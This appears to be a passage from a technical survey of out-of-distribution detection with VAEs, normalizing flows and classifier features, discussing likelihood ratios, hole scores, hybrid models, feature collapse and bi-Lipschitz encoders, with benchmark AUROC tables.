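Their remedy is to take away the low-level codes. The ordinary bound $\mathcal{L}$ uses codes from the encoder at every layer. A second bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, uses the encoder only for the layers above $k$ and draws the lowest $k$ codes from the model's own conditional prior. The model then has to guess the details from the content. For a shirt this works reasonably well. For a digit, the reconstruction turns into something that resembles clothing, and the likelihood drops. The score is the difference,

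$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x),$$

where $\log p(x)$ again cancels.

Rare ID inputs lose some likelihood in the same way, so they may trigger false alarms. When Havtorn and colleagues reconstructed a face wearing sunglasses from successively higher layers, the sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. The user also has to choose $k$, and the best choice presumably depends on the level at which the OOD inputs differ from ID inputs.

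### A prior without a centre

Floto, Kremer and Nica (2021), in *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders*, change the prior so that the centre is no longer the most probable place. They multiply the standard Gaussian density by $e^{\tau\|z\|}$, which makes it proportional to

$$e^{-\frac12(\|z\|-\tau)^2}.$$

The prior's density is now highest on a sphere of radius $\tau$, and the encoder can spread its codes over that sphere without increasing the KL penalty. The encoder's standard deviations are fixed at 1, so a single Gaussian can never match the prior exactly, and every code must carry a minimum amount of information.

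In ten dimensions, the most common distance from the centre of a standard Gaussian is 3, where the log-density is 4.5 nats below its peak. An OOD code at the centre therefore has a higher density than an ordinary code. With a tilt of $\tau = 10$, the density peaks close to the most common distance, which is about 10.8. The log-density there is only 0.35 nats below its peak, while at the centre it is 50 nats below.

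The score, which follows from the bound, is the reconstruction error plus $\tfrac12(\|z\|-r)^2$, where $r$ is the radius at which the KL penalty is smallest. In the experiments of Floto and colleagues with FashionMNIST and ten-dimensional codes, a small tilt $\tau$ gave worse detection than the standard prior because the standard deviations were fixed, but detection improved quickly as $\tau$ grew and became better than with the standard prior. The method is as fast as an ordinary VAE. Its weakness is that the second term depends only on the length of the code, so it doesn't penalize an OOD code that lands in an empty part of the sphere.

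### The likelihood path and its guarantee

*Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* observes that signs that an input is OOD can cancel out in a VAE's likelihood. An OOD input with a poor reconstruction but an unusually central latent code may receive an average likelihood. The paper therefore keeps the means and standard deviations that the encoder and decoder output as intermediate steps in computing the likelihood.

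The paper proves that, under certain conditions, at least one of these quantities reveals an OOD input. The core of the argument is the triangle inequality. Suppose ID and OOD inputs are at least $m$ apart, the VAE reconstructs every ID input to within $r$, and the decoder is $L$-Lipschitz. If the code of an OOD input lies within $\delta$ of the code of some ID input, then their reconstructions lie within $L\delta$ of each other. The OOD input's reconstruction error is therefore at least

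$$m - r - L\delta.$$

With $m = 10$, $r = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\delta = 2$, the reconstruction error is at least 5, or five times the worst error on ID data. So an OOD input has either a code far from the ID codes or a poor reconstruction. Detection is difficult when the encoder gives an OOD input a code close to ID codes and the decoder still reconstructs both inputs well, which requires a very steep decoder.

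An encoder can also satisfy the theorem by being co-Lipschitz with degrees $(K,k)$, which means that inputs whose codes fall in a ball of diameter $D$ are at most $KD + k$ apart. Inputs at distance $m$ then have codes at least $(m-k)/K$ apart. The theorem lets one discard a small share of each distribution, so the two may overlap a little, but it then holds with correspondingly lower probability.

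The guarantee is hard to use for certification because $K$, $k$ and $L$ are hard to measure for a trained network. Finding the distance to the nearest ID code would also require searching the training set, so the detector uses only the code's length, on the grounds that ID codes concentrate near a sphere. A difference in length implies a distance between codes, but two codes of the same length can also be far apart, so the detector loses the theorem's protection against the second kind of OOD input.

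The final detector computes three numbers per image: the reconstruction error, the length of the vector of code means and the length of the vector of code standard deviations. It then fits a classical outlier detector to these numbers on the training data. This follows the common approach of estimating a density in a learned space, here with only three dimensions. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* compares the detector's AUROC with published results for the earlier methods.

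| ID / OOD | Lower bound | Likelihood regret | Hierarchical ratio | Likelihood path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 8% | 88% | 89% | 99% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 87% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 54% | not reported | not reported | 62% |

The improvement on SVHN is striking for a small VAE that generates poor samples, and it supports the claim that the separate parts of the likelihood contain information that is lost in the total. But comparisons between papers need care. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the plain VAE baseline scores 87% here and 20% in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, although the two papers share a basic architecture. The training objective and the form of the decoder's output evidently affect the scores a great deal.

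### Bounding the encoder and looking for holes

None of these methods controls where the encoder maps an input unlike its training data. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, try to control this by confining all codes to a bounded region, so that the encoder can only map OOD inputs to the gaps between ID codes.

One criticism of the standard VAE is that its encoder can fill only a bounded region of the latent space, whereas its Gaussian prior extends to infinity. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the set of possible images is compact, which for vectors of numbers means closed and bounded. The encoder is a continuous map, and continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets, so its outputs are bounded too. The universal approximation theorem, which says that neural networks can approximate any continuous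 function, applies only to compact sets of inputs, so it doesn't cover the decoder, whose inputs are codes from an unbounded space.

Glazunov and Zarras call this a "contradiction", which is too strong. The encoder outputs a Gaussian around each mean, and these Gaussians extend over the whole latent space. A bounded region can also hold almost all of the prior's mass. The practical point is sounder, since training does not control how large the region is or where in it OOD inputs land. In an ordinary VAE trained on MNIST, some outliers had a code coordinate as large as 7, while in one trained on FashionMNIST the maximum was around 4.

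#### Two ways to bound the codes

The latent codes can be placed on a sphere, with a uniform prior over its surface. Adding a single point at infinity to a flat space turns it into a sphere, a construction known as the Alexandroff extension. Glazunov and Zarras trained such a VAE on only the digits 0 and 1. The two classes formed separate clusters on the sphere, and unseen digits such as 9 landed densely in the gap between them. However, the surface area of a unit sphere peaks at around seven dimensions and becomes tiny beyond twenty, so they consider the approach unworkable for larger codes.

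The other option keeps the latent space flat and fixes the encoder's Lipschitz constant at $M$. If all inputs are within $R$ of each other, their code means are within $MR$ of each other. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate gives $R = 1$ for images. Each of the encoder's $K$ layers has a constant of $M^{1/K}$, so that the product is $M$. The layers use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts small groups of values, because ReLU networks with constrained weights cannot represent even the absolute-value function.

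For $m$-dimensional codes, they set $M$ to the whole number nearest $\sqrt{m} + 2$, so that codes can reach the shell where most of the prior's mass lies. This gives $M = 5$ for ten dimensions and $M = 10$ for the seventy they use on CIFAR-10. But $\sqrt{m}$ is a Euclidean distance, while $M$ limits the range of each coordinate separately. The constraint is quite loose on CIFAR-10, because each coordinate can run from −5 to 5 and a standard Gaussian variable almost never falls outside that interval.

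#### The hole score

A hole is a region where the prior density is high but the averaged encoder density is low, like the centre in the two-cluster example. Estimating the averaged density requires the whole training set. Glazunov and Zarras use a cheaper sign. Between two clusters, the decoder has to switch quickly from one kind of image to another, so nearby codes produce very different outputs. Their score draws $N$ codes from $q(z \mid x)$ and takes the standard deviation of the reconstruction log-likelihoods,

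$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(x \mid z_i) - \overline{\log p(x \mid z)}\Big)^2}.$$

A related score uses the spread of the terms in the importance-weighted likelihood estimate. The table compares both scores, computed on VAEs with Lipschitz encoders, with scores from other VAEs. The Bayesian VAE samples many sets of network weights, and its entropy score measures how much the resulting models disagree about an input.

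| ID / OOD | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Bayesian VAE, entropy | Spread of likelihood estimates | Hole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 99.99% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 54.0% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 61.1% | 95.9% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 91.8% |

The hole score does well on all three pairs, though the complexity correction beats it on the hardest one. It did less well on the sphere. For the VAE trained on 0s and 1s, it detected the other digits with an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 96.8% for the plain likelihood of an ordinary VAE with an equally small code.

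#### Do OOD inputs really land in holes?

The pictures of the sphere show it directly for a few digits. For larger codes the evidence is indirect, because a high score does not have to mean a hole. Take a Gaussian decoder with a one-dimensional code, and write $r = x - g(z)$ for the reconstruction error. Ignoring the decoder's curvature, moving the code by a small $\delta$ changes the log-likelihood by about

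$$\frac{\delta\, r \cdot g'(z) - \tfrac12\delta^2\|g'(z)\|^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score is large where the decoder is steep, as one would expect in a hole in the latent space. It is also large, wherever the code lies, when the reconstruction error is large and a different code could reduce it. In that case the score measures how poor the encoder's code is, much as likelihood regret does, but without requiring an optimisation.

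To test their explanation, Glazunov and Zarras put a Lipschitz constraint on the decoder as well, which smooths out the holes. Lowering the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 1 made detection worse, as their explanation predicts. However, a smoother decoder would also weaken the score outside holes, and it reconstructs ID images less accurately, so the experiment does not confirm that explanation.

A different experiment isolates the effect of bounding the encoder by multiplying the pixel values of nearly black images by ever larger factors. With an ordinary VAE, the hole score detected the images perfectly up to a factor of 5, but its AUROC fell to 53.4% at a factor of 9 and to zero at 11. With the Lipschitz encoder, the AUROC never fell below 95%. The constraint thus protects against inputs whose codes would otherwise lie far outside the usual region.

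The Lipschitz constraint may not be needed for the standard benchmarks. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Glazunov used the spread of likelihood estimates from a VAE without the constraint as the score and got 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The Lipschitz VAE had reached 86.4% with the same kind of score. He also found that sampling the network's weights was unnecessary, since a Bayesian VAE, which does sample them, scored 90.9%. Most of the variation in the estimates came from the decoder's likelihood term, and little from the prior or the encoder.

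### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail. Glazunov tested whether the hole score, with a Lipschitz encoder, also detects such inputs. He first used images designed to fool a separate classifier trained on the same data. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that increases the classifier's error, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

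| Training data | Fast gradient sign, AUROC | Carlini-Wagner, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 92.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| SVHN | 86.7% | 77.4% |

He then attacked the VAE itself, looking for small changes to an image that move its code as far as possible. The hole score detected the altered images with an AUROC of 97.9% on MNIST and 93.4% on FashionMNIST. Glazunov concludes that adversarial inputs, like OOD inputs, tend to map to holes.

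To tell whether an unusual input is an attack, Glazunov moves its latent code towards more probable values with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampling method, and decodes it again. After an attack on the encoder, this largely restores the image. On MNIST, the similarity between input and reconstruction changed by 0.37 to 0.42 for these attacks, compared with at most 0.09 for OOD images and for attacks on the classifier. The method cannot tell OOD images from attacks on the classifier. Strong attacks also remain a problem, because they push the code too far for the sampler to bring it back.

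None of these attacks were designed to keep the hole score low. An attacker who knew about the detector could add that to the objective, so the figures are weak evidence of security against a determined opponent.

### When a compressed code helps

Compression helps OOD detection when it discards details that OOD inputs share with the training data, such as the smooth patches and edges found in both house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. A short code can hold fewer of these details, and the hierarchical ratio explicitly discounts them.

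However, an encoder may drop whatever distinguishes an OOD input, as it did with $(1,1)$ in the two-cluster example. The reconstruction error captures the lost information if the decoder cannot reproduce it. A longer code gives OOD inputs more room to differ in their codes, but the VAE also reconstructs them better, which makes the reconstruction error less useful for detecting them. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* tried to get both advantages by taking the reconstruction error from a VAE with one or two latent dimensions and the code statistics from one with about a thousand. Across thirteen comparisons, the pair beat a single VAE five times, lost five times and tied three times. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) treats the size of each layer in a hierarchy as a similar trade-off between attenuating and retaining information.

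No choice of size has solved near-OOD detection. The likelihood path reaches 99% on SVHN but only 62% on CIFAR-100, and 53% on CIFAR-10 images flipped left to right. This is probably because training a VAE raises a bound that improves with pixel prediction, and a code that helps predict pixels for ten kinds of animals and vehicles works nearly as well for a hundred other classes photographed in the same style.

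## The view that density belongs in the features of a trained network

Unlike a VAE's encoder, which is trained to help predict pixels, a classifier's encoder is trained to separate classes such as cats and dogs, so it can discard the colours and textures that most photographs share. Many researchers therefore fit the density to a trained classifier's features. They expect images of the same kind of object to lie close together in this space, so low density should indicate an unfamiliar object and not just an unusual texture.

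Kirichenko and colleagues argue that people define datasets by what the images show, such as faces in CelebA and house numbers in SVHN, so a detector has to respond to content, whereas a flow trained on pixels encodes appearance. When they passed a digit through a flow trained on clothing and averaged its latent code over 40 draws of noise, the edges of the digit were still visible in the code. Their flows also detected OOD images much better on features from the EfficientNet classifier than on pixels, which supports this argument.

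Density is also easier to fit on features because an image has fewer features than pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which ResNet18, a common 18-layer classifier, turns into 512 features. If a density model is wrong by 0.1 bits per dimension, its log-density is off by 307 bits on the pixels but only 51 bits on the features.

The drawback is that the score doesn't reflect any information the encoder discards. For example, a classifier that separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour alone might give a red ball the same features as a ripe tomato. A VAE's reconstruction error could still reveal the ball, but a classifier has no decoder. Classification removes distinctions that don't matter among the known classes, and an unknown class may differ from them in those respects.

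### Fitting a flow to a frozen classifier

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) tested the idea on large datasets in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. Their method works with any trained image classifier:

1. Freeze the classifier's weights.
2. Run the training images through it, with the same random alterations as in its own training, and record the activations of the second-to-last layer.
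3. Divide each feature vector by its length.
4. Train a small flow on these vectors by maximum likelihood, without class labels, for one epoch (one pass through the data). They used a Glow with ten blocks.
5. Flag a new image if the density of its normalized features is below a threshold.

The reason for the third step lies in the classifier's last layer, which multiplies the feature vector $z$ by a weight matrix. Leaving out a constant, the logits are

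$$W^\top z = \|z\|\,\big(W^\top \hat z\big),$$

where $\hat z$ is the vector scaled to length 1. The direction $\hat z$ determines how well the image matches each class, and the length $\|z\|$ stretches all the logits together, which makes the classifier more confident. A very clear photograph of a cat may have an unusually long feature vector, and a flow trained on unnormalized vectors could flag it for that alone. With ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K, normalization raised the AUROC on iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) from 49.8%, which is chance, to 81.8%. It did not always help. With Swin-T, a transformer, it lowered the AUROC on Places (photographs of scenes) from 79.6% to 77.0%.

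The table compares the AUROC of the flow with softmax confidence and the energy score from the same classifiers.

| Classifier and ID data | OOD data | Softmax | Energy | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.6% | 87.1% | 96.1% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-1K | Textures | 80.5% | 86.8% | 98.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 88.4% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
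| ResNet50, ImageNet-1K | Places | 80.5% | 84.0% | 72.5% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-1K | Textures | 81.7% | 78.1% | 92.9% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.2% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-1K | Places | 80.3% | 70.6% | 77.0% |

The flow's 98.2% on Textures is 7.8 percentage points above the best competing method, ReAct, which caps the largest activations before computing the energy score. But on Places, ReAct reached 91.9% with the same ResNet50, far ahead of the flow. Cook and colleagues describe their method as strong on far-OOD data and competitive on harder CIFAR-10 pairs. The iNaturalist result does not quite fit this description, because OpenOOD classes the dataset as far-OOD and the flow on ResNet50 features does worse there than plain softmax confidence.

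Stopping after one epoch mattered a great deal. In one run, AUROC fell from 96.1% at the start of training to 84.4% after a thousand epochs. The likelihood of OOD images rose during training along with that of ID images, and detection got worse long before the loss on held-out ID data began to rise. Early stopping based on that loss would therefore stop too late, and the best stopping point also varied with the OOD dataset. The training uses no OOD images, but the advice to stop so early is based on tests with them.

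Normalization may partly explain why all the likelihoods rise together. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume, so no density over the 512-dimensional space can fit them exactly. A flow can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating its mass in a thinner and thinner shell around the sphere. Halving the thickness of the shell doubles the density at every normalized vector, ID or OOD. This would not change the ranking, so it would not explain the drop in AUROC, for which Cook and colleagues point to overfitting.

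A better density model did not make a better detector either. On CIFAR-10 features, RealNVP reached 92.1% against SVHN and 86.3% against CIFAR-100, Glow reached 97.0% and 85.9%, and a residual flow reached 96.9% and 80.3%. The residual flow was the strongest density estimator of the three but the worst detector against CIFAR-100, the near-OOD dataset.

The arrangement of the features mattered more. Cook and colleagues fitted flows to the features of 80 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and measured two properties of each feature space: tolerance, which is high when features of the same class point in similar directions, and uniformity, which is high when the features spread evenly over the sphere. The AUROC on Textures rose with tolerance (correlation 0.72) and fell with uniformity (−0.68). Classifiers with more uniform features also tended to be more accurate (0.50), so choosing a classifier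 for its accuracy can make detection worse. These correlations are only for Textures, the dataset on which the method does best, and may not hold for near-OOD data.

### Training the density together with the classifier

A flow fitted to the features of a frozen classifier can use only the information that training for classification preserved. A hybrid model trains the classifier and the density model together, so density estimation can also influence the features.

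Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, used the flow itself as the encoder. The image passes through the flow, and a linear classifier reads the latent code. For an image $x$ with label $y$, training maximises

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is needed because $\log p(x)$ sums over thousands of dimensions and would otherwise outweigh the label term. Setting $\lambda = 1/D$, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions, turns the second term into an average per dimension. On MNIST, the classification error was 0.67% without the density term, 0.73% at $\lambda = 0.01/D$ and 4.01% at $\lambda = 10/D$. The smallest non-zero weight was enough to separate the digits from the letters of NotMNIST.

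A hybrid trained on SVHN also separated SVHN from CIFAR-10, with 2.40 bits per dimension on SVHN and 6.16 on CIFAR-10 at $\lambda = 1/D$. But an ordinary flow trained on SVHN also separates the two, and the hard case is training on CIFAR-10 and detecting SVHN. Because of the known failures on such pairs, Nalisnick and colleagues concede that their rejection rule is not guaranteed to work. An invertible encoder keeps all the information in its input, including the pixel detail that makes the density misleading.

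In *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained their own implementation of the invertible hybrid on CIFAR-10, and it again gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Their alternative, OpenHybrid, feeds the 512 outputs of an ordinary encoder to both a classifier and a flow. Trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 99.8% on SVHN and 95.1% on CIFAR-100. When they trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes and treated the other four as unknown, OpenHybrid reached an AUROC of 95.0% and the invertible hybrid 58.3%.

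They attribute part of this success to joint training. When they trained the encoder and classifier first and froze them before fitting the flow, the F-score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.865 to 0.791. This comparison is less conclusive than it looks because the F-score combines precision and recall at one threshold, which they set in every case by adding the same slack of 80 to the lowest training log-density. Log-densities from two different encoders can have different scales, so a slack that suits one may not suit the other. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

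In a later comparison, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) either kept a trained encoder fixed or continued to train it together with the part of the model that estimates uncertainty. Joint training did better here too, on most metrics, and separate learning rates for the two parts helped further. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, pretraining a density-based model on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average detection score over five OOD datasets from 76.9 to 89.1.

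### Why a density loss can reward shrunken features

When the encoder is not invertible, joint training can raise the likelihood without improving detection. Suppose an encoder returns one feature, which follows a standard Gaussian for ID inputs and equals 3 for an OOD input. The density is 0.399 at the centre and 0.0044 at the OOD input, a ratio of 90. If the encoder divides every feature by ten, the ID features have a standard deviation of 0.1, the OOD feature equals 0.3, and the two densities become 3.99 and 0.044. The ratio is still 90 and detection is unchanged, but every log-likelihood has risen by 2.3 nats.

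In $d$ dimensions, multiplying all features by a factor $c$ changes the log-density to

$$\log p_{cz}(cz) = \log p_z(z) - d \log c.$$

With 512 features, halving every feature's value raises the log-density by 512 bits per image, and the encoder can do this repeatedly. The classification loss does not prevent this, because the classifier can double its weights to compensate. OpenHybrid measures its density loss in bits per dimension and gives it a weight of 1, so each halving lowers the total loss by 1. Three halvings lower it by 3, whereas going from random guessing to perfect predictions on ten classes lowers the classification loss by only 2.3.

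Shrinking the features by a fixed factor loses no information, but the density loss also pushes the network towards mapping every input to the same point, which would lose all of it. The features that the classifier doesn't use are the easiest to flatten, because flattening them doesn't hurt classification. Those features might also have revealed an unfamiliar object, so joint training can destroy the information it was supposed to preserve.

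The invertible hybrid cannot raise its density by shrinking its features. Its density is over images, so it includes the encoder's volume term. Halving the scale of the features lowers that term by one bit per dimension, which cancels the gain in feature density. *ANFIC* (2021), a paper on image compression with flows, notes that the volume term generally prevents the codes from collapsing, and that a reconstruction loss has the same effect because no decoder can recover different images from a single code. OpenHybrid has neither the volume term nor a reconstruction loss.

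Experiments outside OOD detection show how quickly an encoder can collapse. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* (2025) trained an encoder directly on a diffusion model's loss, and its codes shrank to nearly a single point. *Latent Diffusion Pretraining for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) compared joint training with and without a VAE's reconstruction and KL terms. Without them, the loss fell to 0.00063 and the codes became almost constant. With an encoder pretrained as a VAE, the loss was still 0.00319 after 20 epochs, but the codes remained informative. Like log-likelihood, these losses reward an encoder for making its outputs easy to model.

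OpenHybrid's results suggest that it did not collapse to this extent, perhaps because the classifier has to keep its classes apart. Charpentier and colleagues found that batch normalization after the encoder, which holds each feature's mean and variance steady, can considerably improve their density-based model. Batch normalization prevents uniform shrinking but not every form of collapse, because the encoder can still make its features copies of one another. Two Gaussian features with unit variance and a correlation of 0.99 have a peak density about seven times that of two independent ones. Other researchers constrain the encoder with spectral normalization. Some then fit a Gaussian to its features, while Cao and Zhang's Deep Hybrid Model (2022) trains the constrained encoder jointly with a flow.

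### Clustered features and a single-peaked base

Even with good features, a flow can have trouble fitting their distribution. A classifier maps images of the same class close together, so its features form separate clusters. The base distribution of a flow is usually a single Gaussian, and a continuous invertible map can stretch it but cannot split it into separate pieces. The fitted density therefore has thin bridges between the clusters, and an OOD input that falls on a bridge can have a density high enough to pass as in-distribution.

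In the VAE example, the two clusters are centred on −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true density midway between them is about $10^{-21}$. By symmetry, a flow maps this midpoint to the centre of the base Gaussian, where the density is 0.399. To match the true density, the flow would have to shrink lengths there by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{20}$. If it can shrink them by at most a factor of ten, the flow assigns the midpoint a density of at least 0.04. This is higher than the true density of an ID input three standard deviations from the centre of its cluster, which is 0.022.

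One remedy is to give the flow the class labels. *FlowCon* (Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) freezes the classifier, which prevents the encoder from collapsing, and trains only a flow on the classifier's features. For each image, the flow produces a latent code and a Gaussian. A contrastive loss trains the Gaussians to give high likelihood to the codes of images from the same class and low likelihood to those from other classes. After training, FlowCon averages the Gaussians within each class and scores a new image by its highest likelihood under any class. This score omits the flow's volume term, so it is a novelty score in the latent space, not a coherent density over the features.

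With ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, FlowCon had an average AUROC of 97.2% on six far-OOD datasets and 94.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.7% and 86.5% for softmax confidence. The results were worse with a WideResNet that has only 128 features. With that network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, FlowCon reached 67.0%, below the 72.9% of softmax confidence. Aathreya and Canavan attribute this partly to the short feature vectors. The method is also sensitive to the weight of its likelihood loss. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, far-OOD AUROC was 75.6% at a weight of 0.05, 83.6% at 0.07 and 75.8% at 0.3. They used 0.07 throughout, but there is no obvious way to find that value without OOD data.

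Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, change the base distribution instead. They draw a sample $z$ from a standard Gaussian $\pi(z)$ and accept it with a probability $a(z \mid y)$ that a small network learns for each class $y$. If they reject it, they draw again, and they accept the $T$-th draw in any case. The resulting density is

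$$p(z \mid y) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a(z \mid y)\,\pi(z)}{Z_y} + \alpha\,\pi(z), \qquad \alpha = (1-Z_y)^{T-1},$$

where $Z_y$ is the average acceptance probability. Where the network learns to reject everything, only the second term remains. With $Z_y = \tfrac12$ and $T = 10$, for example, the density in such a gap is 0.2% of the original Gaussian's. The base can thus have several separate peaks, and the flow no longer has to tear it apart. Training also uses an information-bottleneck objective, which balances modelling the features against telling the classes apart.

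Feng and colleagues applied the method to the logits of Faster R-CNN, a network that locates and labels objects in images. The table gives AUROC for detecting objects of unknown classes in versions of two standard datasets, Pascal VOC and MS COCO.

| Base distribution of the flow | Pascal VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Learned base, no labels | 92.4% | 92.5% |
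| Learned base per class | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Mixture of Gaussians, information bottleneck | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| Learned base per class, information bottleneck | 94.6% | 93.4% |

The full method performs best on both datasets, but the learned base alone improves on the single Gaussian by at most 0.9 percentage points. Most of the improvement appears only when the learned base is combined with the new training objective, so bridges between clusters explain at most part of the errors. The findings of Cook and colleagues are consistent with this, since their flows did best on tightly clustered features even though they had a single Gaussian base. Tight clusters leave more empty space for OOD inputs to fall into, and this benefit may outweigh the harm from the bridges.

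Feng and colleagues also tried the method on a flying robot for inspection and maintenance. They trained YOLOv7, a fast object detector, on 1,000 computer-generated images of a valve and a crawler robot, then used it around real objects, which the flow had to flag as OOD. At low false-alarm rates, the flow caught more of them than the other methods did. It added little running time or memory on the robot's embedded processor, though the robot needs extra time at start-up to estimate $Z_y$ by sampling. Performance was lower than on the benchmarks, which they attribute to how realistic the synthetic images were. A real valve counted as OOD because it was not computer-generated, so the experiment tested covariate shift rather than the detection of unknown kinds of object.

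### Road scenes

Self-driving cars are an obvious use for such detectors, because a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to a known class has no label for a mattress on the road. In an early attempt, *DAAIN* (von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues, 2021) fitted a flow to 1,784 activations sampled from all layers of a frozen segmentation network, and tested it on street scenes altered with fog, frost, colour changes or a vertical flip. The flow did not give the altered images lower likelihoods, so *DAAIN* scored the latent codes by other means.

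This result limits the case for feature densities but does not refute it. The early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, so a sample from all layers contains much of the information that causes flows trained on pixels to fail. The altered scenes also contain no new kinds of object. The argument for features applies to late layers and semantic shift. Taking inputs from a trained network is not enough to make a density reliable.

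More recent work on road scenes relies less on density alone. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attach a flow-based network to a frozen segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a set of German and other European street scenes. For each pixel, it outputs two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that represent the evidence for a familiar and for an unfamiliar object. These are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a distribution over probabilities, whose variance is

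$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

With little evidence either way, $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the variance is 0.083. With $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, the variance is only 0.008. A wide distribution therefore marks a pixel that the network has learned little about.

Unlike Cook's method, this one trains on outliers, using 46,751 COCO images that share no classes with Cityscapes. Kim and colleagues added it to an existing detector, residual pattern learning, which also trains on outliers. FPR95 improved on two of four benchmarks, for example from 4.76% to 3.53% on images of small objects lost on the road, and got slightly worse on the other two. Because both detectors trained on outliers, these results are weak evidence of how well low feature density alone would detect a mattress on the road.

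## The view that the feature map must preserve distances

A density over features can flag an input only if the encoder gives that input unusual features. If an OOD input gets the same features as an ID input, which is called feature collapse, even a perfect density model cannot detect it. To prevent this, some researchers constrain the encoder so that images far apart in pixel space stay far apart in feature space.

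In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues attribute feature collapse to classifiers' tendency to rely on a few convenient cues and discard much of the input.

### What the upper and lower bounds do

A bi-Lipschitz encoder changes the distance between any two inputs by a factor between a lower bound $K_L > 0$ and an upper bound $K_U$. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Without it, a little sensor noise could move the features of a cat photograph far from those of all other cat photographs and cause a false alarm.

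The upper bound does not prevent collapse, since even a constant map satisfies it. If $K_U \ge 1$, the map that keeps only the first of two coordinates also satisfies it, although this map gives $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 100)$ the same feature.

The lower bound rules out both maps, since inputs at distance 100 must have features at least $100K_L$ apart. But the lower bound alone would let the encoder magnify noise. For example, multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000 satisfies the bound with $K_L = 1$, but if that coordinate is mostly noise, the distances between features will mostly reflect noise too.

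The two common ways to impose the bounds are a two-sided gradient penalty and spectral normalization. The penalty raises the training loss when the features respond too strongly or too weakly to the input. It is slow because training has to differentiate the gradient itself. Spectral normalization is faster but controls only the upper bound, so the architecture has to provide the lower bound.

### How residual connections supply the lower bound

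ResNets consist of residual blocks, which compute $f(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is a short chain of ordinary layers. Suppose spectral normalization keeps the Lipschitz constant of $g$ at or below some $c < 1$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \;\le\; \|x-y\| + \|g(x)-g(y)\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-y\|,$$

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \;\ge\; \|x-y\| - \|g(x)-g(y)\| \;\ge\; (1-c)\,\|x-y\|.$$

The block adds a shift to its input. The shifts can reduce the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction $c < 1$ of that distance, so different inputs always give different outputs.

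For a chain of $n$ blocks, the bounds multiply to $(1-c)^n$ and $(1+c)^n$, which loosen quickly as $n$ grows. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the lower bound is about 0.001 and the upper bound about 58, so two images at distance 10 could end up 0.01 apart or 577 apart. Setting $c = 0.1$ tightens the bounds to 0.35 and 2.6, but each block can hardly change its input, which limits what the network can learn.

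If $c$ reaches 1, the lower bound disappears. For example, $g(x) = -x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the block $x + g(x)$ outputs zero for every input. Yet researchers usually choose values above 1, where the argument above gives no guarantee. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, set the coefficient to 3 for a network trained on handwritten digits. Cao and Zhang, in *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set it to 6 for CIFAR images.

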